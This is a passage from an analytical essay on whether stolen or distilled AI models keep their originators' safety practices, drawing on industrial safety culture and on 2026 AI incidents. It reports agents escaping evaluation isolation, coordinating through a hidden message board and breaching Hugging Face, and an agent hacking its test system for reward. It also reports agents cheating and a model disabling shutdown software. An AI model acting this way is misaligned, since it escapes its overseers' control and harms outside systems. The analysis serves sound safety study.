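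The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping it would score higher by chance, but in a few an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A recipient who relied on a stolen model for safety research would need to check its work for cheating, and would be at greater risk if a later model hid its cheating better.

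### What an originator could give away

A recipient may not have to steal safety material. In her Senate testimony, Toner listed the information about advanced AI that would be most valuable to share with the public, the government or outside auditors. The list includes test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue, safety cases, and data on how far companies use AI to automate their own research. She noted that this information overlaps little with companies' trade secrets, which are mainly the models themselves, the methods and data for training them, and chip designs.

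Toner was arguing that companies shouldn't use the fear of theft as an excuse for secrecy about risks. Her observation also suggests that a company could share much of its safety information without giving away capability. A rival that learned how another company's model had performed on a test for deception, and why the company considered the result acceptable, would know more about what to look for in its own model but would be no closer to building a more capable one.

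Toner makes an exception for some material, such as test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she thinks companies should send directly to the government. Her list covers information about safety more than techniques for making models safe. Those techniques can be valuable secrets, as the history of training on human feedback shows. A company that discovers a better way to make models follow instructions may want to keep it to itself, even if publishing it would make everyone's models safer.

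The second premise is therefore too broad. Theft most completely removes the originator's control over how people use the model, and this loss has little to do with unwritten knowledge. A recipient of the stolen model could copy the entire monitoring system but would then be monitoring itself. If it intends harm, published safety work will not replace an outsider who can refuse its requests or close its account.

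A recipient that wants its model to be safe can take the trained behaviour from the weights, download tests and specifications, and perhaps have the model correct its own well-known faults. For that recipient, the premise that stealing capability leaves safety behind holds only for a smaller set of skills. It still needs people who can suspect a problem before anyone has written a test for it, recognise when the originator's safety case no longer applies, and decide whether a doubtful result is serious enough to stop a release.

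## Safety culture and trained judgment

Older industries have studied for decades what makes people suspect a fault early and stop work when stopping is expensive. They call this safety culture. If a thief can't copy it, the second premise still holds in a narrower form.

### A term from Chernobyl

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives the safety of a nuclear plant the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else. The group added that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically.

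In 1986 the group mostly blamed the accident on operators breaking rules. By 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design, because lowering the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Engineers had noticed this at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the Soviet nuclear industry was not in the habit of acting on such knowledge, and nobody corrected the flaw or made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood it.

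The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), divided culture into three levels. *Artefacts* are what a visitor can see, such as documents, equipment and meetings. *Espoused values* are what people say they care about. *Underlying assumptions* are beliefs so familiar that people no longer discuss them, and Schein thought these influenced behaviour most. At an AI developer, the release checklist is an artefact, and "we will delay a launch if we have to" is an espoused value. An underlying assumption might be that a strange test result means the test is broken, or that it means the model is dangerous. A thief who copies the developer's files can get the checklist and the stated values, but the assumption may not be written in any of them.

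From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with unusually few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, summarises what these *high-reliability organisations* have in common. Their staff take small failures seriously, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

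Much of an aircraft carrier's crew changes every few years, and newcomers learn on deck from sailors who arrived a little earlier. A safety culture can therefore outlast everyone who created it, as long as there are always enough experienced people to teach newcomers. A thief who takes only an AI developer's files has no one to teach that developer's safety culture.

A weakness of this research is that an organisation can have a good safety record through luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear forces and found a series of near-accidents behind what looked like an excellent record. An AI developer that has never had a serious accident may likewise have a weak safety culture.

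### What the documents leave out

Interpreting a test takes judgment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many people consider AI evaluation an immature science or even an "art", partly because rewording a prompt can change the result considerably.

A good score can be misleading too. ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI used in 2026, has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before July. If a new model solves one of those, it may have become better at hacking, or it may have found the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training. It broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. A tester who has seen this happen will want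 to know how a model got its answer before believing the score. OpenAI is now building that check into its software, so a thief could copy it, but the next misleading result will probably be misleading in a different way.

Accepting unwelcome results takes a different kind of judgment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test which showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The test was sound and the staff could run it, but the department responded to the result by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

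Somebody also has to raise the alarm, even though doing so may get them in trouble. Weick describes a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The crew sent every aircraft in the air to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation at a formal ceremony. A rule in a manual can require sailors to report lost tools, but whether they do depends a great deal on how the last person who reported one was treated.

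Raising an alarm achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in freezing weather. They had data and were allowed to present it at a meeting with NASA, but managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object is not enough. The organisation has to agree beforehand that certain objections will settle the matter, because otherwise people argue about each one again under pressure.

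Past failures are the hardest case to assess because organisations write so many of them down. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, much faster than in the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Engineers then revised the analysis and the protective equipment. A thief who stole the new analysis would get the corrected figure without having had the accident. People who saw the old estimate fail probably wonder which other worst cases in the document are too mild, and the thief would be less likely to do so.

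Memory of this kind also fades in the organisation that had the accident. If routines are an organisation's memory, as Nelson and Winter thought, a safety check may continue long after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, which makes it easy to cut when the schedule slips. The originator's advantage over a thief therefore depends partly on how well it teaches its new staff.

### General Motors and the Fremont plant

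General Motors tested, at great expense, whether an organisation can acquire a culture by copying what it sees. In 1982 the company closed a car plant in Fremont, California, that was notorious for poor quality and absenteeism. Two years later it reopened the plant as a joint venture with Toyota, called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. Toyota ran the plant and hired most of its workers from the old workforce. Within about two years, the plant's productivity and the quality of its cars nearly matched those of a comparable Toyota plant in Japan.

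One of Toyota's methods used a cord above the assembly line. A worker who saw a problem pulled the cord, and a team leader came to help. If they couldn't fix the problem in time, the line stopped. At the old plant, workers had understood that the line must never stop.

General Motors wanted to use Toyota's methods in its other plants, and it had unusually good access to them. It owned half of NUMMI, its managers worked there, and visitors could walk around freely. Jeffrey Liker, who studies Toyota, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 about a manager whose superior sent him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI so that another plant could look the same. The manager knew that he couldn't photograph good relations between workers and managers. The company's plant in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, copied Toyota's artefact by giving workers a cord, but it kept its own assumptions,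 and supervisors became angry when workers pulled the cord.

Andrew Inkpen found in *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (2008) that a great deal of knowledge did reach the rest of General Motors, largely through managers who had worked at NUMMI, but that this took many years.

NUMMI supports the second premise, since even a willing partner with full access could not get the culture from what it saw and photographed. But the culture General Motors failed to copy was mainly a better way of making cars, which is a productive skill, so the case is equally good evidence that theft leaves capability behind too. As with the bomb designs, that matters to someone who steals a training recipe, but someone who steals finished weights is more like a customer who bought one of the plant's cars and can drive it without knowing how to build it.

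The Fremont workers' experience also suggests that safety culture need not take very long to build. They were largely the same people as before, and they changed how they worked within two years. John Shook, who helped Toyota train them, argued in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that the company began by changing what people did, and that their attitudes followed. But Toyota sent several hundred of them to Japan for training and brought experienced trainers to California. A recipient with good teachers and a real wish to learn might have an *S* of a year or two. Without the teachers, its position may be closer to that of the managers at Van Nuys.

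### Peer review among nuclear operators

The nuclear industry has put more effort than most into spreading safety practice, largely by sending people to other plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators from around the world, including the Soviet Union, set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989.

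In a typical review, experienced staff from other operators spend two or three weeks at a plant. They watch the control room and maintenance crews at work, ask people why they do things a certain way, and compare what they see with good practice elsewhere. Visitors can't tell from a written procedure whether control room staff follow it on a night shift. The team reports to the plant's managers in confidence so that staff can be frank. Operators also exchange written reports of accidents and near misses.

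The operators had a strong reason to help their competitors, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees therefore called his 1994 study of the American institute *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers may have a similar interest in preventing one another's accidents, at least while the public doesn't distinguish much between them.

Peer review has clear limits. The American institute repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little effect. In 1987 the government regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute's criticism had more effect after the closure, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988 after the institute wrote a damning letter to its directors. Tokyo Electric Power belonged to the world association, but its Fukushima plant still melted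 down in 2011.

A recipient hiding a stolen model can't easily invite such a team in, because the visitors would discover the theft. This disadvantage comes from secrecy rather than from being foreign or technically behind. Soviet operators opened their plants to Western reviewers, and a Chinese AI company could do the same for a model it had built lawfully.

### Full compliance and gradual drift

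Two papers from 2026 apply this older research to AI developers, and both give reasons to doubt that a copied safety programme would work. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a component that an organisation can install, like an operating system. In their account, culture affects which actions seem legitimate to people. It may make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, for example, but the pilot still has to do it. They cite experiments in which a team member who plays devil's advocate has little effect on the group when the others know that the dissent is only a procedure. A recipient could copy the originator's organisation chart, including the post of official critic, and still get very little criticism that anyone listens to.

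*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* launch, used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which people come to accept a practice that breaks safety norms because they have followed it many times without disaster. Before 1986, engineers had openly recorded damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. This did not require anyone to be reckless or dishonest. Eventually a launch no longer had to be proved safe, and engineers who wanted to delay it had to prove that it was unsafe.

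Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* is their term for the way that departments and reporting lines keep a warning from those who could act on it, without anybody hiding it.
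- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as inspectors and the people they inspect grow close. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees had done much of the regulator's certification work.

This suggests that theft can create false confidence even when no documents are missing. A recipient might run a stolen model confidently because the originator's customers had used it for months without serious harm. But that record was partly due to filters and monitoring that stayed with the originator.

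The evidence for drift at AI developers is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them well, and they accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also concede that what is known about AI developers, such as the departures of safety researchers and the repeated revision of safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning. They propose distinguishing the two by whether a company's policies change after new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or after a competitor's move, which would suggest drift.

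### How much do the originators have to lose?

Both papers also support the objection that originators have little safety culture for a thief to leave behind. Barkett and colleagues call the leading laboratories "adolescent institutions", none of them much more than a decade old. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the industry's typical faults. Checking one another's work, a basic habit in high-reliability organisations, also seems rare in AI safety research. Navaie (2026) examined ten papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded this small pilot, but its margin of error still puts the true share of papers citing any such check below 28%.

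The best public evidence on how these companies behave under strain comes from the summer of 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be isolated while taking the ExploitGym evaluation. In May, agents had begun using an internal server as a message board, and some had found a way to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not have to stop.

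On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team's repair inadvertently erased the message board, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board, and a few days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff had first seen the behaviour.

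This looks like structural secrecy. Several people at OpenAI knew something important, but nobody with the authority to stop the work connected what they knew in time. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A thief could have copied the software and still made the same mistake about where to use it.

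Anthropic had lapses too. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to an error in a contractor's test environment. The first case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

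Anthropic's lapse over biological weapons was more basic. In May 2025 it first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover conversations with contractors until April 2026, eleven months later, which Anthropic itself disclosed in a risk report. So an originator can fail to apply its own safeguards to some conversations even when nothing has been stolen.

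The companies' subsequent actions are better evidence for the second premise. OpenAI quarantined the model chiefly responsible, paused part of its training and moved staff to security and safety work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also began to write clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the staff who received the alert on 27 June would not have needed to prove that the evaluation was dangerous, because somebody else would have had to show that it was safe to continue.

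Anthropic started searching its evaluation records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own mistake two days earlier, and found incidents of its own within a week. It later added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

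These responses count partly against the premise, because some of what the companies learned is now in writing. Anthropic needed only a public announcement to know what to look for, and a recipient could read the same announcement. It could also quickly copy the 30-minute rule. But whether the rule works depends on how the company treats the first engineer who pauses an expensive run over a false alarm. OpenAI's staff may have learned from what happened in July that nobody will punish them for this, while a recipient's staff would have the rule without that experience.

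The incidents are evidence that the companies can respond, but not yet that they have a strong safety culture. The changes look like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, since they followed an accident. But both companies were also under pressure from journalists and Congress, and OpenAI from state attorneys general as well. Most of what is known comes from the companies' own accounts. The evidence would be stronger if the new rules held when a competitor was about to release a better model. Part of the capacity to respond lies outside the companies. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. A recipient working in secret, in a country where nobody could question it, would lack much of this outside pressure.

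The objection is therefore partly right, because a weak safety culture at the originator does narrow the difference between its safety and the thief's. But *S* runs until the recipient's practice is *adequate*, and the originator's failures don't shorten it. If a company with hundreds of specialists took nearly eight weeks to stop a problem its staff had already seen, adequate practice is probably harder to build than the safety frameworks suggest.

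### What outside auditors can observe

Comparing an originator's safety culture with a recipient's requires measuring both, and published documents are of limited use for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture because its framework explicitly mentions making awareness of risk part of daily work. In Schein's terms, the score measures an espoused value, so a recipient could earn the same score by copying that passage into its own framework.

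Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors see much more, including records of how companies make decisions, and that they interview staff. The paper distinguishes four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and look at the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues would examine culture in depth from time to time, because it changes slowly, and use continuous automated checks for things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

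With enough access, an auditor could learn a good deal about the skills that documents leave out:

| | Records an auditor could read | What the records would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Judging test results | Notes on why staff accepted or rejected a result | Whether they would doubt a misleading result of a new kind |
| Raising the alarm | The number of concerns, and how long each took to get an answer | Concerns that nobody dared to raise |
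| Stopping work | Logs of who paused a run, and who restarted it | Whether anyone would pause a run that the company badly needed |
| Remembering failures | Incident reports and the changes that followed | Whether new staff know the reasons for those changes |

The most informative records are probably those of decisions in which the company gave something up to be cautious. An auditor could also stage a false alarm and see who responds and how quickly. But people behave better when they know someone is watching, and they can't easily describe assumptions they no longer notice. Nuclear review teams deal with these problems by staying for weeks and including people who have done the same job.

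The outside investigation at OpenAI was much shorter. The company brought in METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They say the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

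The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, not the staff's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, whereas their own report covers events from 26 June. Neither period includes late May, when the internal team first noticed the message board, so the investigation could reveal little about why that warning went no further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, search the training data and interview staff for an inquiry to be thorough. METR was also due to review Anthropic's incidents.

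Outsiders are unlikely to have any of this access to an organisation running a stolen model. Its safety culture might be better or worse than the originator's, and they would have to guess which from the harm that became visible.

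## Distillation as a test of what copying transfers

Since there is no known stolen frontier model to examine, distillation is the best available test of what copying transfers. American companies allege that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a large scale. Several of the accused firms publish their models' weights, so outsiders can measure how capable those models are and how well their safeguards work. If copying transfers capability more easily than safety, these models should do much of what the originals can but refuse harmful requests far less often.

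### How a copier decides what to take

Developers call the model that supplies the outputs the *teacher* and the model that learns from them the *student*. The basic method has four steps:

1. *Choose prompts.* The copier writes tasks that call on the skills it wants, often thousands of variations on one theme.
2. *Collect outputs.* It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it.
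3. *Filter.* It discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or of no use to it.
4. *Train.* It adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the remaining answers to the same tasks.

The copier decides before training which of the teacher's behaviours the student will see. A student can learn to refuse by imitation, but a teacher refuses only requests it has learned to treat as harmful. A copier that sends a million ordinary programming tasks will collect hardly any refusals, even if it isn't trying to avoid them, and a filter that keeps only completed tasks will remove any that appear. A copier that wanted the refusals could send dangerous requests and keep every answer.

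*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also describes ways to use a teacher without training the student on its answers. The copier can use the teacher to find errors in other training data, or to grade the student's attempts at a task so that training rewards the better ones. The copier writes the grading instructions, so the teacher's own safety standards affect the grades only if those instructions allow it.

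DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If Anthropic is right about the purpose, DeepSeek was using distillation to make a model more restrained about politics rather than about weapons or hacking.

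### The allegations and the denials

Anthropic made these claims in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure they used, and that industry partners who had seen the same activity confirmed some of this. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

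The later figures are much larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes how Anthropic in June accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that by autumn Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and naming at least seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February. It also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude within ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi models.

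The US government made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

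Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts doubted this when the White House claimed it in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and Infobae describes Zhipu, not Moonshot, trying to copy Fable. Anthropic published only a selection of cases, so this neither supports nor refutes the agencies' claim.

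China rejected the advisory shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to hold talks (Associated Press, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, Chen and Li (2026) report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The commerce ministry's spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't answer the allegations about fraudulent accounts.

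Most of the evidence is in the records of American companies that compete with the accused firms, and outsiders can't check it. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and Toner told the Senate there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models.

Toner was much less sure how far distillation had helped Chinese companies. It can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but she said it cannot copy a whole model. She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason these companies keep up, and said public information doesn't show how much it contributes. The agencies' word "core" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports.

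Token counts don't settle the question. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The other firms, and DeepSeek itself by July, would have collected far more.

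### What tests of the models found

Anthropic states that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but it also makes the weaker claim that they are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards. It gives no measurements for either claim, but others have tested the accused firms' models.

The widest gap comes from a 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when the testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them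 from their task. The gap in answered requests is too large to put down to presentation, though the announcement also had a political purpose, since it included a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

More recent results are mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's software, where no bad intent was stated. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

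The biology comparison has a serious flaw here. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as someone who downloads the weights might do. This fairly compares how easily a user can misuse each model, but a separate filter may have blocked questions that the American model itself would have answered. Someone who stole the weights would not get the filters, so the stolen American model might behave much more like GLM-5.2.

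*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the study doesn't compare how often the models refuse.

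Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while they got through 28.5. On the 41 browser tasks, it never gained full control of the software, which the best models did about 20 times. If Kimi K3 is partly a copy, the copying left a good deal of capability behind too. The same goes for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) judged to be about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro did not test safeguards.

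The most recent test of a DeepSeek model comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use.

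Anthropic also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and concluded that people can easily get round its safeguards, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. This fits the general pattern, but Anthropic was accusing Z.ai of copying its models.

These results support a limited version of Anthropic's claim. The accused firms' models refuse some requests, but they have often given more help with dangerous ones than commercial American models have. The evaluations don't show that distillation is the cause, because the testers didn't know what the firms had copied or how else they had trained the models.

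### Traits that transfer through outputs

In small experiments, researchers can control how the teacher model behaves and which examples the student model is trained on. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher an unsafe behavior and tested whether a student acquired it from examples that never showed it.

The teacher was a version of Meta's Llama model with eight billion weights. The researchers trained it on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. They then had it write plans for 400 harmless jobs, such as reading files, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, on the remaining plans. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks. When dealing with a suspicious file, for example,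 it could delete the file or choose something milder, such as archiving it.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model. Some of the increase was unrelated to the bad habit. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks, with every deletion replaced by a reversible action, and its student still acted destructively in 6.9% of trials. They thought the short plans had taught students to commit to an action at once. They then let the agents investigate before acting and ran their commands in a simulated system. The first student destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

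The researchers used a second language model to look for hints of deletion in the training plans, and it found one suspect plan in 1,200. Removing that plan didn't reduce the effect. The student also did about as well as before on general tests of ability, and it mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy things. An ordinary check of the student or its training data could therefore have missed the problem.

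The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When the student was a Qwen model instead of a Llama, the average rose from 16.2% before training to 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended below the starting rate. Earlier research also found that traits pass through unrelated data mainly when teacher and student share a base model. Claude and the accused firms' models presumably don't share one, so hidden transfer between them is probably weaker. The largest model in the study had 32 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

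Caution can transfer too. The student of the reversible teacher chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks where deletion was correct, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Dang and colleagues had not filtered the reversible actions out of the student's training data, so it may simply have imitated them. But distillation relies on imitation, so a copier that trains on a careful teacher's outputs may unintentionally get some of the teacher's caution.

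Censorship in DeepSeek's V4 Flash, by contrast, did not carry over to a student model trained on its outputs, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. V4 Flash refuses politically sensitive questions or gives answers favourable to the Chinese government. CTGT, an American company that sells distilled models, trained the student and expected some of the censorship to transfer. On the detention of Uyghurs, V4 Flash's answer was that there was no evidence the camps existed, while the student's was that evidence showed the state had held people in them.

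The difference may come from how often each behaviour shows up. A habit such as acting without looking first can affect almost any plan, so a student can learn it from harmless examples. A refusal about one subject appears only when that subject comes up, and CTGT designed its student for financial work. If this is right, a firm that distils Claude's programming skills may also get some of its carefulness as a programmer, but not its refusal to help make a pathogen. Two experiments on different models are too few to establish this, and CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is harmless.

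### Why the accused firms' models refuse less

Suppose that the accused firms' models would still refuse less in a comparison without filters. There are at least three possible explanations.

The safeguards may have been *lost in copying*, because the copier asked about other things. This fits the CTGT result and the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, which mostly targeted programming, reasoning and tool use. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the firms also train their own base models and refine them in ways besides distillation, and GLM-5.2 learned somewhere to refuse openly malicious requests.

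The copier may have deliberately discarded refusals before training. Infobae reports that Z.ai "cleaned" the reasoning it had extracted from Claude, but doesn't explain what the company removed. It may have been errors, mentions of Claude's name or signs of caution. Nobody outside the company can tell without seeing the data before and after cleaning.

The firm may never have made safety a priority, in which case its models would refuse just as little if it had never queried Claude. Political censorship is some evidence for this, because a company that can train a model to avoid questions about dissidents knows how to train one to avoid a subject. The differences between the accused firms also suggest that their own choices matter. Z.ai's model answered fewer dangerous biology questions than its Chinese competitors, and DeepSeek's models became safer within one generation. But DeepSeek might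 also have improved by copying more of Claude's good behaviour, since Anthropic accuses it of a very large copying campaign that July.

All three explanations predict a capable model that answers too much, so test results alone can't tell them apart, and more than one may be true of the same model. Estimates of capability have the same problem. CNAS notes that Chinese models do relatively well at software and science and worse at abstract puzzles. This could be because software and science skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers chose to concentrate on them.

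For a direct test, researchers would train a firm's base model twice, once on the firm's own training data alone and once with the distilled data added, and compare how often the two versions refused. CNAS proposes a similar experiment for capability, but notes that analysts have neither the model nor the data and that a full-scale version would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

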